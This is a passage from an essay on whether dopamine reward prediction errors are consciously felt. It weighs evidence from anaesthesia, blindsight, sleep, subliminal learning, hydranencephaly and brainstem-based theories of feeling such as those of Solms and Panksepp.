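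A flash of light also released dopamine in the basal ganglia of anaesthetised rodents, according to a study cited in *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons* (Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues, 2017). The basal ganglia include the striatum, so dopamine can reach at least one of its main targets under anaesthesia. This helps answer a defender of felt errors who objects that activity in the midbrain is not yet a broadcast.

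It is harder to show that the rats felt nothing. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of calling a stimulus aversive when the animal can't show dislike, but they use the word because the same pinch would be aversive to an awake rat. The reports of the volunteers woken from anaesthesia suggest that an unresponsive subject can still have experiences. An unresponsive rat might feel vaguely worse when its dopamine neurons slow down, even if it doesn't feel the pinch.

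That possibility is hard to rule out, but nothing supports it. The defender could more plausibly reply, as with propofol, that the drug removes something else that every feeling needs. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that whatever the brain broadcasts across itself is conscious.

### Rewards signalled in a blind field

Brain damage can remove one kind of experience and leave an animal awake. For example, some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes, respond to things in the affected part of their visual field though they are apparently unaware of them. This is called blindsight.

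Takakuwa and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost this area on one side of the brain. While a monkey looked at the centre of a screen, a cue appeared above or below the centre, in the affected part of its visual field. In one position, the cue was followed shortly by 0.17 millilitres of juice, and in the other by 0.06 millilitres after a longer wait. After 12 days of training, the monkeys licked more in anticipation of the larger reward. When the researchers swapped the positions, the monkeys' licking gradually changed to match.

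The researchers also recorded from 24 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. These responded more strongly to the cue for the larger reward. The difference began 122 milliseconds after the cue appeared, compared with 112 milliseconds when the cue was in the intact part of the visual field. The neurons responded only weakly to the juice, as the standard theory predicts for an expected reward.

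The researchers then silenced part of the superior colliculus with a drug. In the five neurons they followed throughout, the response to the large-reward cue almost disappeared, and the juice now produced a strong response because, without a usable cue, it was unexpected. This is good evidence that the neurons were signalling something like a prediction error, even though the part of the cortex that normally processes such cues was missing.

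The experiment is weaker evidence about experience. Takakuwa and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that these monkeys have impaired visual awareness and didn't retest it. Damage of this kind also makes a monkey need more contrast to detect a target, which is not the same as seeing nothing. Even a monkey that doesn't see the cue might suddenly feel hopeful, or notice that it has started licking. The experiment therefore shows that dopamine signals can occur without normal sight, but not that they can occur without pleasure.

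The signal may not have reflected value, either. All the cues predicted juice, so Takakuwa and colleagues couldn't tell whether the neurons were responding to how good the reward was or just to how much the cue mattered. Later work on the colliculus leaves this unsettled. In *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli*, Zhang, Dufour and colleagues found that the colliculus in rats and mice develops responses to a visual cue during training, and that these responses drive those of the dopamine neurons. But *Superior colliculus projections drive dopamine neuron activity and movement but not value*, also based on rats, concludes that the colliculus's input to dopamine neurons doesn't drive value.

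Monkeys with blindsight can learn new behaviour from a cue in the affected visual field. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, they searched a blank screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a cue that predicted reward appeared when they found it. They learned where the area was even when the cue appeared in the affected field, although they searched differently than with a cue in the intact field.

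### Dopamine in sleeping animals

A defender of felt errors could cite sleep as counterevidence. In the recordings that Kishida and Sands review, surprising events produced no bursts in sleeping animals. If the signal disappears along with consciousness, perhaps the two are linked.

*Response of dopaminergic neurons in cat to auditory stimuli* (1983) reports the original recordings, made while cats heard clicks during waking and sleep. The dopamine neurons' response shrank as the cats entered deep, slow-wave sleep. It disappeared only in REM sleep, when the eyes move rapidly, and returned when the cats woke up. If the response tracked consciousness, we might expect it to be weaker in deep sleep than in REM sleep, because people are more likely to report vivid dreams when they wake from REM sleep.

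Being awake isn't enough for a strong response, either. Strecker and Jacobs (1985), in *Substantia nigra dopaminergic unit activity in behaving cats*, presented sounds and lights while cats were eating, grooming, looking at rats they couldn't reach, or standing in ice water. The dopamine neurons responded far more weakly than when the cats sat quietly. A cat in ice water is presumably conscious and uncomfortable, but it may pay no attention to a click. So the response seems to depend more on how free the animal is to attend to outside events than on whether it feels anything.

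The dopamine system also stays active during sleep. In *Behavioral correlates of dopaminergic unit activity in freely moving cats* (1983), Steinfels, Heym and colleagues found no significant change in the firing rate or pattern of dopamine neurons as cats went from quiet waking through slow-wave sleep to REM sleep. *The Role of the Substantia Nigra Pars Compacta in Regulating Sleep Patterns* describes an experiment in which neurons in the ventral tegmental area began firing in bursts 10 to 20 seconds before REM sleep and continued until it ended. Those bursts might accompany the feelings in dreams, or they might have nothing to do with feelings.

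An outside event can also wake an animal without a detectable dopamine response. In *Dorsal Striatum Dopamine Levels Fluctuate Across the Sleep–Wake Cycle*, a tone and the sudden opening of the cage door both woke mice immediately from non-REM sleep, but only the door opening triggered dopamine release in the monitored part of the striatum.

Sleep changes several things at once, so any of these patterns is hard to interpret. *Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses* reports recordings from epilepsy patients who heard clicks, words and music while awake and asleep. Their auditory areas kept responding strongly during sleep, but the sounds produced a much weaker change in brain rhythms that probably reflects feedback between areas. Workspace theory requires signals to travel in both directions, so it can explain why sleepers rarely hear such sounds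 without any appeal to dopamine. A weaker dopamine response might also result from the reduced feedback.

### Learning from cues that people can't see

People can report what they saw, so experiments with very brief images offer a more direct test. The best-known one on rewards is described in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008). In each session, 20 people played for money with three unfamiliar symbols. On every trial, one symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two patterned images that hid it, and the player chose a risky or a safe response. The risky response won £1 with one symbol, lost £1 with another, and did neither with the third. The researchers told players that they wouldn't see the symbols and should follow their intuition.

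The players won an average of £7.50 and were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time by the end. A player who guessed or always made the same choice would have ended with nothing on average. When the researchers finally showed them the symbols, the players preferred the ones that had predicted wins, though none reported having seen any before.

The players were in a brain scanner while they played. When the result appeared, activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction errors that a standard learning model calculated from each player's choices. When the hidden symbol appeared, activity in the same region followed the symbol's learned value. Pessiglione and colleagues note that this second signal could equally be a prediction error, because an unexpected symbol that predicts a win raises the expected reward. The scanner doesn't measure dopamine, but this is the pattern we would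 expect if dopamine neurons responded to symbols that people hadn't consciously seen.

### Did they really not see them?

This conclusion depends on how the researchers measured awareness. If a few players glimpsed part of a symbol, they could have worked out the rule consciously. The researchers excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts. A few such players could raise the group's average.

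To check the other players, the researchers showed them two hidden symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they noticed any difference. This is a fairly strict test, because a player only has to notice a change, not recognise either symbol. They were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers also calculated a measure of sensitivity called d′, which corrects for people who prefer one answer:

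d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

A hit is answering "different" when the symbols differ, a false alarm is answering "different" when they are the same, and z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations. Someone who answers "different" for 60 per cent of both kinds of pair has a d′ of 0, while someone who answers "different" for 69 per cent of the different pairs and 31 per cent of the identical ones has a d′ of about 1. The players' average d′ was 0.08, which was not reliably above zero.

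The test could still have missed a little awareness. A player needed about 71 correct answers in 120 trials to score significantly better than chance, so someone whose true accuracy was 55 per cent would usually be classed as unaware. The group average makes it unlikely that many players were this accurate, but the test may also have been harder than the game, because it required comparing two flashes from memory rather than using one glimpse.

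Pessiglione and colleagues found no significant link between how well players did on this test and how much money they won. But the correlation was 0.26, and with 20 people only a correlation above about 0.44 would have been significant, so the data can't exclude a moderate link.

Other researchers prefer to ask people whether they saw anything. This may count someone as unaware when she had a faint impression but was too cautious to mention it. With a strict test, someone might answer better than chance without any visual experience, as people with blindsight seem to, and be wrongly counted as aware. The same performance can therefore count as conscious or unconscious learning, depending on the measure.

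Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people learned from unseen cues in two experiments with gains and losses of money, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Lina Skora and colleagues argue that people have to be aware of a cue to learn from it in this way, so the basic finding is still in dispute.

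### An unseen cue and an unfelt reward

Even if the players saw none of the symbols, they saw the money they won or lost at the end of each trial. They could enjoy every win and regret every loss, so the prediction errors at that point accompanied conscious outcomes. Only the earlier error signal, when the hidden symbol appeared, might have occurred without a feeling.

The researchers did not ask the players how they felt at that moment, and had encouraged them to take the risk if they had "a feeling they were in a winning trial". Suppose the student from the exam study plays this game and her dopamine rises after a hidden symbol that predicts a win. She might feel slightly hopeful and choose the risky response without being able to say why, as a defender of felt errors would expect. The experiment is evidence against this view only if she chose correctly without even a hunch.

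If Skora and colleagues are right that such learning needs awareness, their finding gives the defender little support. People might need to be aware of a cue to learn which response to make, without feeling the error signal that drives the learning.

Rewards that people can't feel would be a better test. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of animal sentience, describes an experiment in which people who had been addicted to opioids pressed a lever for very small doses of morphine that they said they couldn't feel. As with the low doses of cocaine, the drug seemed to influence what people did without causing any pleasure that they noticed. But the experiment didn't measure dopamine errors, and people who say they can't feel a drug may mean that they aren't high, not that their mood is unchanged.

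The review also describes an experiment in which people gripped a handle harder for larger sums of money when pictures of the sums appeared too briefly for them to see. The researchers had told them in advance that a stronger grip would earn more, so the experiment tested effort, not learning from reward. It suggests that a signal of value can make people try harder without their consciously seeing the reward.

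### Wanting without liking

Effort and enjoyment may depend on different systems in the brain. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine makes animals *want* rewards but doesn't make animals *like* them. They call this wanting incentive salience, a pull towards a reward or a cue for it that holds attention and makes the reward worth working for. Ungless and colleagues mention incentive salience as something that dopamine neurons might signal in addition to errors.

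Some evidence comes from rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum, which stop eating and would starve if nobody fed them. Yet these rats still lick their lips much as healthy rats do when researchers put sugar water into their mouths, and they gape at bitter tastes. Human babies' reactions to sweet and bitter tastes resemble those of rats. Raising dopamine can make rats work harder for something sweet without showing more signs of enjoying it.

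Berridge and his colleagues have also found small sites in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where opioid-like drugs increase these signs of liking. One is in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and another is in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from it. These sites are evidence against the view that a chemical has to spread widely to produce pleasure. However, the change might start in a small site and be felt only when its effects spread. In workspace theory, for example, such a site could belong to the evaluation circuits.

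Licking doesn't prove that a rat feels pleasure. Rats still lick in response to sweet tastes after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the higher parts of the brain, and babies born without most of their cortex respond similarly. A rat might therefore keep licking even if it no longer enjoyed anything. If so, the results from rats without dopamine show only that dopamine isn't needed for an early, possibly unconscious, reaction to taste.

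Human reports don't establish whether the chemical signal and the feeling can occur separately, because the results of the music experiment and other drug studies conflict. People can also want something without enjoying it, as many people with addictions know, so the wanting itself may be felt. More dopamine might then change a person's experience without making it more pleasant.

The sugar experiments also provide limited evidence against the claim that prediction errors are felt, because a rat that gets the sugar it expects has little or no prediction error. A defender of that claim could say that the pleasure of tasting sugar is different from the pleasure of a good surprise, and that only the second depends on dopamine. To test that, researchers would need to compare responses to expected and unexpected sweetness in animals or people with little dopamine.

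### Can someone like something without feeling it?

Piotr Winkielman and Berridge go further and argue that liking itself can be unconscious. In an experiment with Julia Wilbarger, they flashed a happy or angry face too briefly for people to notice, then showed a neutral face and asked whether it was male or female. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change.

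Winkielman and Berridge conclude that the faces produced a positive or negative reaction that the participants did not feel. This would fit Carruthers's view that valence can be unconscious.

The experiment may not show unconscious liking. Mood ratings are rough, and a person may have a small or brief feeling that doesn't change her rating, especially if she is thinking about something else. Drinking more is also at least as much a sign of wanting as of liking, so the happy faces may have made the drink more attractive without producing any pleasure, conscious or not. The experiment also didn't measure dopamine, so even a clear case of unconscious liking would not show that an error signal had spread through the brain without being felt.

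The findings put different amounts of pressure on the argument's two premises, the one about dopamine and the one about broadcast.

| Finding | Premise it weakens | Escape that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A pinch changes dopamine firing in anaesthetised rats | The broadcast premise, if the rats feel nothing. The cells that fire more also count against a single signed error. | Feeling may need an awake brain as well as a broadcast. |
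| Dopamine neurons respond to light in anaesthetised rats | The broadcast premise, but weakly, because the researchers first had to release the colliculus from inhibition | As above. The response may also signal a sudden event and not an error about reward. |
| Dopamine neurons signal reward in a monkey's blind field | The broadcast premise, if the monkey feels nothing when the cue appears | The monkey may feel hopeful without seeing why. |
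| Responses to clicks shrink in deep sleep and vanish in REM sleep | Neither directly | Clicks are not rewards, and sleep also reduces feedback in the brain. |
| People learn from symbols they report not seeing | The broadcast premise, if they have no hunch | They may feel the error as a hunch, or may have glimpsed the symbols. |
| People work for morphine they say they can't feel | Neither directly, without a measurement of dopamine errors | They may have had a slight pleasure that they didn't notice or report. |
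| Rats without dopamine still show signs of liking sugar | Neither. It weakens the broader idea that all pleasure depends on dopamine. | Good surprises may feel pleasant in a different way from sweet tastes, and the signs may not reflect feelings. |
| Unseen happy faces make thirsty people drink more | Neither directly. It weakens the assumption that every positive reaction is felt. | The feeling may be too small for a mood rating, or the faces may increase wanting only. |

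## Can a diffuse state be felt without being broadcast as a content?

Several neuroscientists and philosophers think pleasure and displeasure can be felt without being broadcast as contents, much as people in a heated office can feel warm without reading a memo about it. On their view, a chemical change across the brain could make the student's evening feel brighter or bleaker even if the thought "this is better than I expected" never enters her workspace. If they are right, dopamine's failure to meet the six requirements for conscious access doesn't show that nobody feels it.

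### States and channels

The neurologist Marsel Mesulam describes two kinds of pathway in the brain's large networks, "anatomically addressed channels" that transfer information and "chemically addressed pathways" that alter the general tone of behaviour.

A channel function carries specific information from one place to another, as when neurons pass "85" from the visual areas to the memory systems. It depends on which cells connect to which. A state function changes the way many cells work at once, mostly those with receptors for the chemical. Sleepiness, for example, changes how the student reads, remembers and moves, and it feels like something even though it isn't about anything in particular.

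The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp built a theory of emotion on this contrast. *Affective consciousness* (2005) separates the brain's information-processing functions from its "affective state functions", and proposes that feelings consist of large-scale patterns of activity in emotional systems that all mammals share. *At the interface of the affective, behavioral, and cognitive neurosciences* (2003) suggests that thinking resembles digital computation in fast-firing neurons, mostly in the cortex, while feeling is a slower, analog process in regions below the cortex, which are rich in long-acting chemicals. Panksepp thinks these lower regions may generate raw feelings without help from higher ones.

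He supports this with a brain-imaging study in which Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people experience strong emotions. Blood flow changed significantly at 189 sites. Most of the increases were below the neocortex (the large, folded outer part of the brain), while the neocortex mainly showed decreases. But a count of sites can't show that the neocortex contributes nothing, because a few active areas could be essential even if many others become less active.

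Even if Panksepp is right, dopamine may not be the chemical of pleasure. He thinks small proteins called neuropeptides play a large part in feeling, and he and Solms connect dopamine with a system they call SEEKING, which makes animals explore and forage. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) describes the feeling that accompanies foraging as expectant interest. So a rise in dopamine might feel like eagerness to open the grades app, which is closer to wanting than to liking.

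### Felt uncertainty

In the late 1990s, the neuropsychologist Douglas Watt argued that emotion belonged in theories like Baars's early one, in which the brainstem and thalamus distribute contents from the cortex. He treated emotion, attention and the control of action as three overlapping states of the whole brain, which makes emotion more than one of the many contents of consciousness. His anatomical case rested on the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain that organises basic emotional reactions. It exchanges signals with the reticular-thalamic system, so it can adjust large parts of the brain together. Emotion could therefore influence everything a person is conscious of, though something could have that influence without being felt itself.

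Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019) that researchers who start from vision have chosen the wrong example. People can see and learn without being conscious of what they see or learn, so in his view an explanation of vision will never show why it comes with experience. Nobody has an unconscious feeling, he says, so he looks for the purpose of consciousness in feeling.

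A feeling must be felt by someone, but we can't infer from this which brain processes are feelings. Carruthers, who thinks valence can be unconscious, could accept Solms's use of the word "feeling" and still say that much of what happens in the upper brainstem is unfelt valence.

The more substantial part of the theory concerns what feelings do. Solms thinks feeling becomes useful when an animal has several needs and can't predict what will satisfy them. He doesn't think thermostats are conscious, or the body's automatic regulation of blood pressure. An animal that is both hungry and tired can't eat and sleep at the same time, and no fixed weighting of hunger against tiredness will suit every situation. Its brain therefore has to keep the needs apart as different kinds of quantity and decide which comes first. Solms thinks it does this through the different qualities of feeling. The animal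 feels bad when it moves away from a state it needs and its uncertainty grows, and good when it returns and its uncertainty shrinks.

Solms and the neuroscientist Karl Friston express part of this mathematically. Free energy, F, measures how badly a system's model of the world fits what it senses. For a single quantity,

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

The prediction error, e, is the difference between what the senses deliver and what the model predicted. The precision, ω, is the system's estimate of how reliable that error signal is. To reduce F, the system changes ω at the rate

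½(1/ω − e²)

which becomes zero when ω = 1/e². Suppose the error stays at 2 and ω starts at 1. At first, F = ½(4 − 0) = 2. The precision then falls until it reaches ¼, where F = ½(1 + 1.39), or about 1.19. If the error were only 0.5, the precision would rise to 4 instead.

Higher precision (a larger ω) also gives an error more effect on what the system does and believes. Solms thinks the brainstem's arousal chemicals set precision by changing how strongly neurons respond. *How & Why Consciousness Arises*, his earlier paper with Friston, describes this process as a feeling when seen from the inside and, when seen from the outside, as arousal that adjusts the neurons' responses. *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, which summarises his book, compares the feeling and the arousal to lightning and thunder, which both come from the same electrical discharge, so neither produces the other.

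This is very close to the claim that people feel what neuromodulators do. But Solms places the feeling at two different steps. In some passages, a person feels the error left over after an action. The periaqueductal grey registers this error, and the error then causes the arousal chemicals to change. In other passages, the adjustment of precision is itself the feeling. If the first account is correct, neuromodulators carry out the consequences of a feeling that has already occurred. Solms also writes that feelings typically include both steps, which makes the chemicals part of the feeling, but he doesn't say how large a part.

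The equation also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, because it squares the error. Errors of +6 and −6 have the same effect on precision. Solms gets the difference from biology. The states an animal predicts for itself are the ones it needs to survive, so leaving them is bad and returning to them is good. This works well for thirst but less well for exam results, because he describes pleasure as things turning out as expected, and the student did not expect an 85. He could answer that the grade makes her less uncertain about something she needs, such as passing the course. Her pleasure would then depend on that need and not on the reward prediction error, which would be just as large if she had been certain to pass anyway.

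The dopamine error comes late in Solms's account. An unmet need first produces a feeling, the feeling drives the animal to forage with the help of dopamine, and the cycle of reward errors then records what satisfied the need.

The felt state Solms describes is also less diffuse than it first appears. He writes that an animal can't feel all its needs at once, so they have to compete. The winner is a specific need that guides choices in unfamiliar situations. That resembles at least two of the requirements for a workspace broadcast. A workspace theorist could accept much of this and conclude that Solms has found a small workspace in the midbrain, with neuromodulators spreading the result.

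### Children born without most of their cortex

The best evidence for these theories comes from children with hydranencephaly, in which a stroke or similar event before birth destroys most of the cortex. If these children feel pleasure, the networks that Dehaene considers essential can't be necessary for it.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker joined an internet group for the children's families and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. In a passage that Solms quotes, Merker reports that they smiled and laughed, and cried or arched their backs when something upset them. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. They preferred particular toys, tunes and people, and some had learned to kick hanging trinkets to make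 a noise. Some had brief seizures in which they stopped responding, and their parents could tell at once when a child was "back". In an earlier study, Shewmon and colleagues assessed four such children and judged all four conscious by the usual standards of a neurological examination.

Solms and Panksepp argue that surviving patches of cortex don't explain this behaviour, because in autopsies such patches were scarred and cut off from the thalamus. The children are blind even when some visual cortex remains, which suggests that this cortex doesn't work.

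The children's behaviour is much richer than a newborn's reflex to a sweet taste, so it would be rash to assume that they feel nothing, but it would also be "a leap" to assume that they do feel, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Hidden Spring*. Smiles and preferences are behaviour, which Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) treat as a separate component of emotion from conscious feeling in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*. Merker's observations were also informal, with no comparison group, and he saw the children alongside adults practised at reading their moods.

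If the children do feel pleasure, then feeling is possible without a cortex, but the student's feelings might still depend on hers. The children lost their cortex before birth, and young brains can reorganise extensively. Solms himself points out that if surgeons remove a child's left hemisphere early enough, the right one can take over its functions. The brainstem of a child with hydranencephaly may similarly have taken on work that it doesn't do in other people.

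Adults who lose part of the cortex avoid this problem but provide weaker evidence. An infection had destroyed the whole insula on both sides of the brain in one of Damasio's patients. According to the neuroscientist Bud Craig's theory, he should have had no sense of himself as a feeling subject. Yet when an interviewer suggested that his mind belonged to somebody else, he asked when the brain transplant had happened. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that the case counts only against theories that depend on the insula, since the rest of his cortex could have supported his feelings.

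### Electrical stimulation and brain damage

Researchers can also produce emotional reactions directly by electrically stimulating certain regions below the cortex, which makes animals behave in organised ways, such as attacking, fleeing or exploring. *Cross species affective neuroscience decoding of the primal affective experiences of humans and related animals* (Panksepp, 2011) reports that animals will work to turn such stimulation on or to escape it, depending on the site, and that stimulating comparable sites in people produces comparable feelings. These rewarding and punishing effects persist in animals whose neocortex has been removed. The periaqueductal grey needs the weakest current, which Panksepp takes as a sign that feeling first evolved there.

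The weak current isn't very convincing evidence that the feeling arises at the stimulated site, since a small push on a switch can turn on a light somewhere else. The other results are harder to dismiss, but neither the human nor the animal evidence is complete. People can say what they feel during stimulation, but the stimulation also affects their intact cortex. Animals without a neocortex avoid that problem but can't report what they feel. Panksepp connects the two kinds of evidence by arguing that if the same kind of circuit produces the same behaviour in people and animals, it probably produces the same feeling.

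LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies how animals respond to threats, explains the human reports differently. In a passage that Solms and Panksepp quote, he says that people feel fear during stimulation of the amygdala because the amygdala eventually sends inputs to working memory, which the brain labels as fear, and not because the amygdala itself feels afraid. This explanation fits the human cases as well as Panksepp's does. It implies that animals without a neocortex react without feeling. Panksepp finds this implausible, but nobody has been able to check it.

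Damage to the brainstem is less useful for deciding between the theories. Solms reports that the smallest brainstem injuries that cause coma are in or near the parabrachial nuclei, small groups of cells in the pons. He argues that if destroying a structure abolishes consciousness, and destroying the cortex doesn't, then consciousness comes from that structure. The neuroscientist Christof Koch thinks such deep nuclei only enable consciousness and don't provide its contents. The injuries alone fit one account as well as the other, so Solms's argument depends on whether people and animals without a cortex are conscious. The injuries also don't implicate dopamine in particular, since its main source is higher up, in the midbrain.

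Vegetative patients, who can be awake but seem unaware, raise a problem for Solms. If arousal in the upper brainstem feels like something by itself, some of these patients presumably have feelings they can't show. That is possible, and it would matter greatly for their care. However, the Times Higher Education review notes that cortical networks are the best guide to who is recovering from coma or a vegetative state. A defender of Solms could reply that doctors measure recovery by responsiveness, which may need the cortex even if feeling doesn't.

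Solms also points to psychiatric drugs, most of which act on the brainstem's neuromodulators and can change mood and anxiety. The common antidepressants that block serotonin reuptake begin to do so within hours, but patients usually wait weeks to feel better. If mood were simply what the chemical change felt like, it should improve much sooner. The delay suggests that the drug starts some slower change in the brain, and that the patient feels the effects of that change.

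### Is the cortex necessary?

*Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives on the brain basis of emotional experience* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017) brought these disagreements together. Panksepp and Solms argued for the view from animal research, while Richard Lane and Ryan Smith represented researchers who mainly study people. Each pair presented its position, criticised the other's and replied. They ended up agreeing that future work needed to find out whether activity below the neocortex is sufficient for a feeling, or whether it is necessary but the cortex must also represent the emotional response.

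The dispute is partly about what counts as a measure of feeling. Panksepp and Solms assume that rewards are rewarding *because* they feel good, and their main evidence that an animal feels something is that it will work for stimulation or avoid it. They regard this as a hypothesis to keep until one of its predictions fails. But anyone who thinks an animal can learn from rewards without feeling them will not accept the measure. Birch's example of disconnected spinal cords that learned to avoid harm is a reason for caution about it. Lane and Smith's side can compare what people do with what they say they feel, but this method is biased toward finding that feeling involves the cortex, because people need the cortex to describe their feelings.

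LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, give the cortex a larger role. They reject the view that evolution programmed emotions into circuits below the cortex. Those circuits detect threats and prepare the body to respond, but LeDoux and Brown argue that they do so unconsciously. In their theory, a person feels afraid when networks in the cortex form a higher-order state, which represents what is happening in her at a lower level. If they are right, a wave of dopamine could change the student's behaviour, attention and even heartbeat, but she would feel good only once her cortex represented her as being in a good state.

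Solms and Panksepp would say that this confuses having a feeling with knowing about it. They think someone can be happy without being able to recognise it. Following the psychologist Endel Tulving, they separate raw experience from thinking about the world, and both from reflecting on one's own experience. A toddler having a tantrum plausibly has raw experience without much reflection on it. LeDoux and Brown can answer that the lower-level representation needn't be a thought in words, and that toddlers may well have it. But if they allow that, it becomes harder to say what a small child has that a rat lacks.

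This exchange is hard to settle because every report of a feeling depends on access to it. When the student moves a slider to say how happy she is, her happiness has become available to her planning and movement systems, even if it wasn't a moment earlier. A feeling that never became available would not show up in her reports.

### Pleasure as a way of processing

The philosophers Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson defend a version of the diffuse view that doesn't depend on the brainstem. They argue that a sensation's pleasantness consists in how the mind processes the information the sensation already carries, not in something extra that it represents. A hot shower feels wonderful to someone who has come in from the snow and unpleasant to someone who has just run ten kilometres in July, though both may register the same temperature. The warmth makes the first person want to stay and reinforces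 the behaviour that led her there, while it does the opposite for the second. On this view, pleasure and displeasure are these different ways of processing the warmth.

If so, the student's brain need only broadcast the 85, without the representation of value that accompanies it in Carruthers's account, as long as her motivational and learning systems handle the 85 in the right way.

Neuromodulators are better suited to this role than to carrying a message, because they change how the brain processes information that arrives by other routes. The dopamine signal's lack of detail is also no longer an objection, because the signal doesn't need to specify what went well when the 85 already does.

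But neuromodulators change processing in many ways that aren't pleasant. For example, acetylcholine can make a faint pattern easier to see without making it nicer to look at. The theory therefore needs a criterion for which changes amount to pleasure. One candidate is changes that make a person want more of the experience and learn to seek it, but these can apparently occur without any feeling. The players who learned from hidden symbols processed those symbols as worth betting on, and may have felt nothing about them. Aydede and Fulkerson could require the sensation itself to be conscious. Their view would then be a compromise with workspace theory, in which broadcast makes the 85 conscious and the manner of processing makes it pleasant. They would still need to explain why processing a conscious content in this way produces a feeling as well as changing the person's preferences.

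Moods are perhaps the best candidate for a feeling that isn't about anything. The philosopher Laura Sizer proposed in 2000 that a mood is a change in how the mind works rather than a representation of something. After scoring 58, the student may remember her other failures more easily, expect the worst of next week and read a friend's short reply as cold. Her low mood is the bias that makes all of these thoughts more likely. A slow change in neuromodulators could produce such a bias, which could last for hours, as the students' feelings did in the exam study.

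This explains something the simple argument about dopamine bursts can't. But the drug evidence gives it little support so far, since levodopa didn't change the mood of healthy volunteers. People can also have the bias without noticing any mood. Someone may snap at her family all evening and sincerely deny being irritable. Either she feels irritable without recognising it, as Solms and Panksepp would probably say, or her mind is working in an irritable way without her feeling it. Sizer's account of what moods do is compatible with both.

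### Value as part of the network

Kishida and Sands's dynamic affective core falls between these diffuse states and the broadcast of a content. It is the shifting network from Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's theory, with the dopamine and serotonin systems added. In the original theory, the network is a cluster of neurons that, for a fraction of a second, interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain.

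The student's heart is only an enabling condition for her experiences, because it doesn't exchange signals with her cortex quickly enough to belong to such a cluster. Dopamine neurons are better candidates, since they respond quickly to signals from much of the brain and then affect their targets. On this view, the +6 helps to shape one large pattern that also includes the number on the screen, and she experiences the whole pattern as good news. She doesn't feel the +6 by itself, and no other system reads it as a message.

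This gives a defender of felt errors a principled way to explain why the anaesthetised rats presumably felt nothing, even though their dopamine neurons still responded to a pinch. If the anaesthetic had broken up the integrated network, the response could not have become part of it. The same explanation works for a dopamine burst that affects only learning in the striatum.

On this theory, whether the error is felt depends on how dopamine neurons interact with the rest of the network, not on how widely dopamine is released. A signal that spread less widely could also produce the right interaction. The theory also doesn't explain why a positive error should make the pattern pleasant instead of merely different. A conscious network that includes the systems that track value will probably reflect value, but Kishida and Sands still need a reason to think that reflecting value is the same as enjoying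 it.

### A puff of air to the eye

Kauvar and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested how an unpleasant sensation turns into an emotional response. They puffed air at the eyes of mice and at those of hospital patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Both species blinked at each puff. They also tended to keep their eyes closed afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that the puffs bothered them.

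In both people and mice, a fast signal first spread across the brain, followed by a slower pattern that continued for much of the next second. The researchers then gave ketamine, an anaesthetic, at a dose low enough for the patients to stay awake. The fast signal remained, but the slower pattern was much weaker. The patients still blinked at the puffs, but they stopped protecting their eyes between puffs and found the puffs less unpleasant.

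After a puff of air, the fast signal still spread widely through the brain, and the patients could still feel the air on their eyes, but it bothered them less. This counts against the idea that reaching the whole brain is enough for displeasure. The unpleasantness seems to depend more on the lasting state that usually follows the signal.

Panksepp and Solms could welcome that result, because they would expect a feeling to be a lasting, widespread state. Workspace theorists can explain it too. They also require a content to last long enough for other systems to use it, and ketamine may have stopped the brain from sustaining an evaluation such as "this is nasty" while leaving the sensation intact. The patients' descriptions can't show which explanation is right, because the patients had to notice how the puffs felt to describe them.

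The experiment also doesn't link the slower activity to dopamine. The electrodes recorded electrical signals, and ketamine is best known for blocking a receptor for glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another. The lasting state could therefore come mostly from neurons in different regions keeping each other active, with neuromodulators affecting how long it continues. The puffs weren't reward prediction errors of known size either, so the results don't show whether a worse surprise would have produced a stronger or longer state.
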